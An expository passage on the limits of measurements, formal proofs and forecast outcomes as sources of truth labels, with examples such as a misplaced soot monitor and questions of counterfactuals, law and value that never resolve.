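Measurements and formal proofs can also supply labels. A monitor can record how much soot is in the air, and a proof-checking program can verify every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. Measurements, proofs and forecast outcomes all estimate truth more directly than a vote does, but each applies only to exactly what was measured, proved or forecast. A city can place its air monitor upwind of a factory, where it may miss the factory's soot. A mathematician can prove a formal statement that differs subtly from the intended theorem. Forecasts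 depend on who writes the rules for settling them, and a government that controls the official unemployment figure can control the outcome of a forecast about it.

Many disputed questions never resolve in this way. Nobody can observe what employment would have been if a state had not raised its minimum wage, although repeated studies can narrow the range of plausible answers. Some historical disputes depend on records that no longer exist. Questions of law and value have no outcome to wait for. A forecaster can learn whether Russia still administers Crimea in January 2028, but no event on that date will show which country has legal title to it.
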